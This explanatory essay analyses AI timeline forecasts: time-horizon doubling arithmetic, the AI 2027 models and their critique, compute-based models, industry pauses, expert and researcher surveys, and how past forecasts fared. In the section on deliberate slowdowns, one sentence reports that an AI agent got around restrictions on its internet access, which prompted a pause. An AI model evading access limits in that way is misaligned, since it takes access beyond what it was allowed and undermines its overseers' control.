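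The wait equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. A tenfold error in the starting or required horizon adds or removes 3.3 doublings, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. That moves the date by a year at 3.6 months per doubling, almost two years at seven months and three years at 11. An error in the doubling time is worse because it scales the whole wait. Going from 3.6 to seven months delays the date by 32 months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the starting horizon would have to be more than 400 times shorter, or about two seconds, to cause the same delay.

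Measuring the pace more accurately would therefore help more than measuring today's horizon more accurately. The 95% interval around METR's 3.6-month doubling time runs from 2.1 to 4.9 months, which by itself spreads the date from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Even a hundredfold error in today's horizon is only about seven doublings, which would move the date by two years if each takes 3.6 months and by more than six years if each takes 11.

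The calculation takes its starting point from real work and its doubling times from a benchmark, but those doubling times may not apply to real work. OpenAI's own records imply very different dates depending on how often the AI has to succeed. The 80% horizon hardly rose between March and October 2026. At that pace, it doubles in almost two years and reaches a month around 2044. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, and on that trend it reaches a month in mid-2029. Both trends are based on success rates from just two months of the year, so neither is reliable.

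AI's contribution to research could also change the pace. If the horizon would double every seven months without the recent acceleration, it would reach a month in March 2032. If progress is now twice as fast, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic, the horizon would reach a month in mid-2029. METR's low and high estimates, 1.3x and 3x, would give December 2030 and August 2028. But according to Infobae, METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

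Changing one input at a time also hides how the inputs interact. At seven months per doubling, requiring a working year instead of a month adds about two years, and the compute slowdown adds three. Together they add almost eight years, moving the date to January 2040, because all the extra doublings fall in the slow period. A forecaster who is slightly too optimistic about several inputs can therefore be wrong by much more than the table shows.

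### When the doubling time itself changes

These dates also rest on the assumption that every doubling takes as long as the last. If the first takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one month in June 2030. If each takes 10% more time, it does so in February 2035. The data are not yet enough to tell which pattern is right, so the forecaster's choice of curve can move the date by years.

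The time horizon model behind *AI 2027* is the best-known example. Its builders gave a weight of about 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, showed what this curve implies. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, an endless series of doublings takes

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

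The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting length. Even if the AI began with tasks that take a person a nanosecond and needed to reach tasks that take a trillion years, the curve would reach that target before 2030.

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (AI Futures Project, December 2025) argues that nobody should lower the starting horizon without also adjusting the doubling time. It argues that doublings get easier because the AI becomes more capable, so a less capable AI belongs earlier on the curve, where each doubling takes longer. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an AI whose horizon is ten times shorter would need about 40% longer for its next doubling. This answers the nanosecond example, but it also means that, for a forecaster who believes in shrinking doublings, a starting horizon ten times shorter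 delays the date by more than the simple rule's 3.3 doublings.

In their reply, the forecasters also defend the curve. They say they should have given this kind of growth more than a 45% probability, mainly because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. That argument doesn't establish how sharply the curve bends. Lifland tried to estimate that from his own experience of programming, without first working out what his answers implied. Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks, he estimated that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last. Comparing weeks with years, he got 30%. If the first doubling takes seven months and difficulty translates directly into time, the infinite series of doublings takes 100 months at 7% but only 23 months at 30%. Lifland says his intuitions are weak evidence, though there is little better evidence.

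Taken literally, the curve also ends implausibly. With the original settings, AI would go from tasks that take a thousand working years to tasks that take ten thousand in about five weeks, less time than a large training run takes. The forecasters call the curve the best approximation they found at that level of simplicity.

Past data are a poor guide to which curve to choose. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both matched about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, without endorsing any of them. The table shows when each of the six reaches the 80% horizons that two *AI 2027* forecasters considered enough for a superhuman coder: 1.5 months for Nikola Jurkovic and ten years for Lifland.

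| Assumed growth | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve, including AI's help with research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the pace of 2024 and 2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

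Both curves that predicted a horizon of 1.5 months by mid-2026 have since proved wrong. The steady curve at the older pace looks too slow, because it implied an 80% horizon of about one hour in spring 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours. Growth could still level off at ten hours, since the best models' 80% horizon on METR's tasks is probably around seven hours. But titotal chose ten hours arbitrarily, and no one can estimate such a ceiling from the data until growth has clearly begun to slow.

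A one-time jump could also be mistaken for a lasting speedup in the evidence that AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. Zvi notes that the company's public models alone could fit a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos, and the old pace otherwise. The unreleased models that METR saw no longer fit that pattern. At seven months per doubling, a one-time jump of two doublings brings the date forward by 14 months. Halving the doubling time brings it forward by 32 months if the target is a one-month horizon, and by more if the target is longer.

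Ordinary mistakes can move the date as much as the choice of curve does. Lifland's median in the time horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after corrections for everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few smaller problems. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Nine months of the delay came from fixing one programming error, which had made the model imply that AI had sped up research since 2022 by far more than the 3% to 30% that Jurkovic believed.

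The forecasters say corrections of this size are normal in a young field, and argue that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal thinks such models mostly create false confidence, and recommends plans that would work in very different futures. Both can be right if nobody treats the model's date as more precise than a couple of years.

### Biological anchors and Davidson's model

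Older models based on computing power have the same weakness. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* compared the computing power developers could afford in future years with estimates of what the human brain uses, and gave a median date of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes to the assumed efficiency of biology can move the date by decades. Their review, most of which was drafted by language models, gives no worked example, but the claim is easy to check.

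Suppose that AI needs a thousand times more training compute than the forecaster assumed. If compute grows 5x a year, developers make up the difference in a little over four years. If growth has fallen to 1.5x a year, roughly what better chips alone provide, it takes 17 years. As with time horizons, an error in the target moves the date most when progress is slow. Cotra's method also assumes that a machine with as much computing power as a brain can be made as capable as one, a more basic doubt that correcting the numbers can't remove.

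Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds the feedback from AI to AI research. Its inputs include how easily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how much more efficient training becomes. According to Sarma and colleagues, the result depends mostly on two uncertain numbers: how fast AI takes over research tasks and the highest share of them it can ever take over. The highest share matters so much because people still have to do the remaining tasks. If their time is the only limit on labour, as in Kwa's model, raising that share from 90% to 99% makes research labour 100 times as fast instead of 10 times.

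The AI Futures Project, which borrowed many ideas from Davidson, says that correcting some of his key estimates moves his model's median from about 2040 to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues report a shift of the same size after the model was updated with newer trends, though both may be describing the same recalculation. They also say that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either Cotra's model or Davidson's.

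Kokotajlo gives a more extreme example in the reply to titotal. Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, had published an analysis assuming that running transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computation than running GPT-4, which Kokotajlo thought was far too high. If the cost of running AI falls tenfold a year, that assumption alone accounts for eight to ten years of the analysis's timeline.

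### A deliberate slowdown

Most model-based forecasts, like the AI Futures Project's, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Forecasters who extend a trend usually make this assumption without stating it, because the trend comes from years in which the leading companies rarely slowed down deliberately.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to pause some of their AI training, at least briefly. OpenAI said it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August. Anthropic said it paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, but still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

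Pauses this short probably delay the date by a few weeks at most. A complete halt that lasts a month delays a later milestone by about a month, compared with the 33-month wait on the fastest trend in the table. These pauses covered only part of the companies' work. New chips kept arriving and researchers could keep designing the next model, so the companies may have made up some of the lost time.

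A longer pause at one company also has a limited effect, because the date depends on which developer builds the system first. If the leader stops for a year and its closest rival is three months behind, the first system arrives three months late, unless the rival also slows down.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for more than this. In September he called for a slower pace, to gain an extra year or two before the most powerful systems arrive. If the whole industry slowed down by that much, the July 2029 date in the table would move to between July 2030 and July 2031, and the March 2032 date to 2033 or 2034. A one-year delay moves the date about as far as a tenfold error in the starting horizon does at 3.6 months per doubling.

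A partial slowdown has to last longer than the delay it produces. If developers ran at half speed for two years, that would delay the date by one year. If they ran at half speed from January 2027 until the horizon reached a month, the date would move from July 2029 to early 2032. No slowdown was visible by October 2026, when METR still put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace.

A forecaster who wants to predict what will actually happen can include a slowdown as a probability. The invented forecast used earlier to explain medians gives a 47% chance of arrival by the end of 2031 and 57% by the end of 2032, so its median is around April 2032. Suppose that forecast assumes no slowdown, but there is a 30% chance that governments or companies delay everything by two years. With the delay, the chance of arrival by the end of 2032 is what the original forecast gave for the end of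 2030, or 34%. The combined chance is 0.7 × 57% + 0.3 × 34%, or about 50%, so the median moves to the end of 2032. A 30% chance of a two-year slowdown therefore adds about eight months, less than changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to five.

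## Forecasts by panels, surveys and markets, and how past forecasts did

Researchers can also ask people when they expect human-level AI, instead of extending trends. People can allow for things that most models leave out, such as politics, but they seldom have to show how they reached their answers. Their dates range from about 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

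In a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the experts gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. If it does, their median date is 2050, and Forecasting Research reports that they see a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' answers gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so they consider arrival by 2035 possible but unlikely.

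Superforecasters used to be more doubtful. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament the Institute ran with 169 forecasters, in which the 80 superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 20.5%. The 2026 answers imply about 40% by 2047. The two groups answered different questions, so the doubling is only a rough guide to how far opinion has moved.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon. When the survey opened, the best model could do 90-minute software tasks with 80% success. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public said 2037. The working-week time horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra suggests that the best models' 80% horizon is now around seven hours. If so, the experts' date could turn out to be three years too late.

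However, moving the experts' whole forecast three years earlier would still give a median of 2047. Most of the time in their forecast comes after AI can do a day's programming, so they evidently think AI will still be far from doing every office job at that point. Being wrong about the next few years of software need not change that view much.

### The survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

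The table shows the years by which researchers put the chance at 50%. The dates for occupations in the 2022 and 2023 rounds come from Sarma and colleagues. The date for the 2016 round is based on the researchers' estimate of 122 years.

| Survey round | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
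| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates have become earlier since 2022 and the gap between them has nearly halved, but AI Impacts still can't fully explain the gap. Even the forecast for tasks covers physical work.

The 2042 estimate is probably outdated, because researchers gave it when the first reasoning models were a few months old. Their date for when AI could do every task had moved five years closer since the previous round, and two more years at that pace would bring it to 2032. The 2032 figure is only a guess, since the date moved just two years between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts also thinks its survey underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from.

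### Markets and economists

Sarma and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, prediction markets put AGI in the 2030s. Unlike most surveys, markets reward people for being right, but the reward is weak for distant dates because a trader who correctly bets on 2035 may wait nine years to be paid.

Economists have forecast what AI will do to the economy rather than when it will match professionals. The largest recent exercise is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 401 ordinary Americans, 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with very accurate records, according to a summary of the same title from the Forecasting Research Institute (2026).

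Economists in one survey considered three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the "moderate" one, it does almost all of those that take five days. In the "rapid" one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does better than every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. On average, the economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61.4% chance.

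Yet the median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow only 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-term forecasts. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected 3.5%. Growing at 3.5% rather than 2.5% for 20 years would make the economy about a fifth larger, a substantial gain but not one on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050.

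Karger and colleagues then found that people disagreed mostly about the economic effect of very capable AI, not about how soon it would exist. A modest growth forecast is therefore weak evidence that an economist expects such AI to arrive late.

### Forecasts from people who build AI

The heads of AI companies give much earlier dates. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. Tom's Guide interpreted this as 2028 or 2029 in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In May, Hassabis had said 2029 or 2030, according to NDTV.

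Hassabis's estimate hasn't moved steadily. In January 2025 he said "three to five years" in an interview (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). A year later, at Davos, he said five to ten. His October estimate points to roughly the same date as the one from January 2025, so his forecast hasn't always stayed the same number of years away. News outlets also disagree about his earlier dates, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

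At Davos, Demis Hassabis said AGI must have every human cognitive ability, including the ability to come up with a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, as well as physical skills. AI could do most professional work long before it met that standard. Gary Marcus quotes these remarks in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), agrees with the definition and expects no AGI this decade. Hassabis has listed what is still missing, including learning from new experience, better memory and more consistent reasoning.

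He also has a financial interest in the subject. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that he is chief scientist of Alphabet, chairs DeepMind's board and runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that raised $2.1 billion this year. Early dates can help AI companies attract money and staff. Hassabis has acknowledged that he sometimes uses urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously.

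NDTV reports similar dates from his competitors. In February 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of superintelligence within two years, and Dario Amodei has pointed to 2027 or soon after. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest person would probably arrive the next year, or within two years, a period that has nearly run out. This doesn't show that the other forecasts are wrong, and company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else. But they also have products to sell, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

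Ajeya Cotra, who works for METR rather than an AI company, published forecasts on her blog Planned Obsolescence early in 2026. She gave a 5% chance that AI would beat the world's leading expert in every domain, at comparable speed and cost, by the end of the year. She gave a 10% chance that AI could do nearly all of a leading AI company's research by then.

### Why the dates differ so much

Wording can move a forecast by decades. In AI Impacts' survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks added 56 years. A loose definition can make the date earlier. The publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within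 two years, which puts the median at around 2029. But even under this definition, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

Different groups can also give very different answers to the same question. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest's annual forecasting survey asked about high-level machine intelligence, using AI Impacts' definition. According to Epoch AI, half of the 421 respondents expected it by 2030, twelve years earlier than the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed. AI Digest had recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, and most of those who worked in AI had at most five years' experience. The two surveys summarise their answers somewhat differently, but most of the twelve-year gap must come from who replied.

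The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a much later date than the AI Futures Project, even though the project's target, TED-AI, sets a higher standard of quality. In April 2026, Kokotajlo expected TED-AI around mid-2029 and Lifland around mid-2033. The panel's target is stricter in other ways, because it requires success in every office occupation, a commercial product, and agreement from most panelists. The panel also allows for deliberate slowdowns, which the AI Futures Project leaves out. If these differences added five years, more than a decade of real disagreement would remain.

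Much of the disagreement is probably about whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose only to 18% if AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. The AI Futures Project expects rapid acceleration at about that point, so it could agree with these forecasters on when AI will manage a month-long project and still disagree by many years about when later advances will come.

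Wording has also caused problems with the panel's other results. In 2025 the Institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the Institute then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Suppose a panelist sees a 10% chance of progress so fast that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid", and otherwise expects 20% to choose it. The panelist should answer 26%, although the chance of clearly rapid progress is only 10%. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the Institute corrected the description but said its main findings were still valid. The mistake doesn't affect the 2050 date, which comes from a different question.

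*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between people. Even a panel whose members all agreed would therefore leave a wide range of dates.

### How earlier forecasts did

AI Digest's respondents also predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

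| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
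| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but OpenAI gave many respondents a hint by announcing, while the survey was open, that its o3 model had reached 24% on FrontierMath. Cotra answered about a week before the announcement. She underestimated progress on FrontierMath and overestimated it on nearly every other benchmark, but still finished third.

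The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed threefold growth, which would have raised that total to only $19 billion, while actual growth was 4.8-fold.

Forecasts from the following year mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by several groups, as well as his own. In August 2025 he joined the Institute's panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100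 billion by July.

Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and only company leaders tended to be too optimistic. What those leaders predicted would take six months usually took six to 18. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years for AGI also took one to three times as long, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. However, this pattern in six-month predictions may not hold for predictions over several years.

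Todd attributes his errors to the speed-up of 2024. He couldn't tell whether it would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. All these forecasts came due within about two years and depended on a single trend, so their scores are closer to one test than to dozens of independent ones. If the speed-up had faded in 2025, the same cautious forecasters would now look accurate.

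*AI 2027* was among the more accurate forecasts. Todd, citing the AI Futures Project's August update, says that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. At that rate, events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and spring 2029. But the scenario relies on AI research speeding up greatly during 2027, so the rate could easily change.

The overall figure also averages very different results. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But its curve for time horizons was far above the best models' level by late 2026. The AI Futures Project did the grading itself, and someone who gave more weight to time horizons would get a lower figure.

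Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Employment among young workers shows some signs of change. Karger and colleagues cite a US study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. But a Danish study found a similar decline that wasn't strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI.

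### From benchmarks to professions

Someone who predicts benchmarks well may still be wrong about when AI will match professionals. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer the earlier date. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who argues that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how much benchmark progress means for real work, and less about how fast that progress will be.

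Small effects on GDP don't show which forecasters are right either. Kokotajlo and Erdil could both have predicted them for 2026, because even forecasters with early dates expect the largest effects after AI can take over whole jobs. AI revenue is more informative, since customers pay for AI that they find useful. It has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected, which is evidence against the idea that AI is improving only on tests. But a company can pay a lot for an assistant that still needs an employee to direct it, so revenue is better evidence that AI is useful than that it can match the employee.

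Mathematics is the best case for benchmarks, because rapid progress on a benchmark came shortly before progress on open problems. In December 2024, AI researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The median expert on the Institute's panel later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 an OpenAI model apparently did so, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas.

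It is much less certain that the same will happen in law or management, because a strategy, unlike a proof, often can't be checked. Forecasts about long, messy tasks would be a better test, and Cotra made a few. She thought that by the end of 2026 AI could probably organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, but probably not a wedding for 100, which would involve finding a venue, negotiating with caterers and repeatedly changing the seating chart. Nobody seems to have scored those two predictions.
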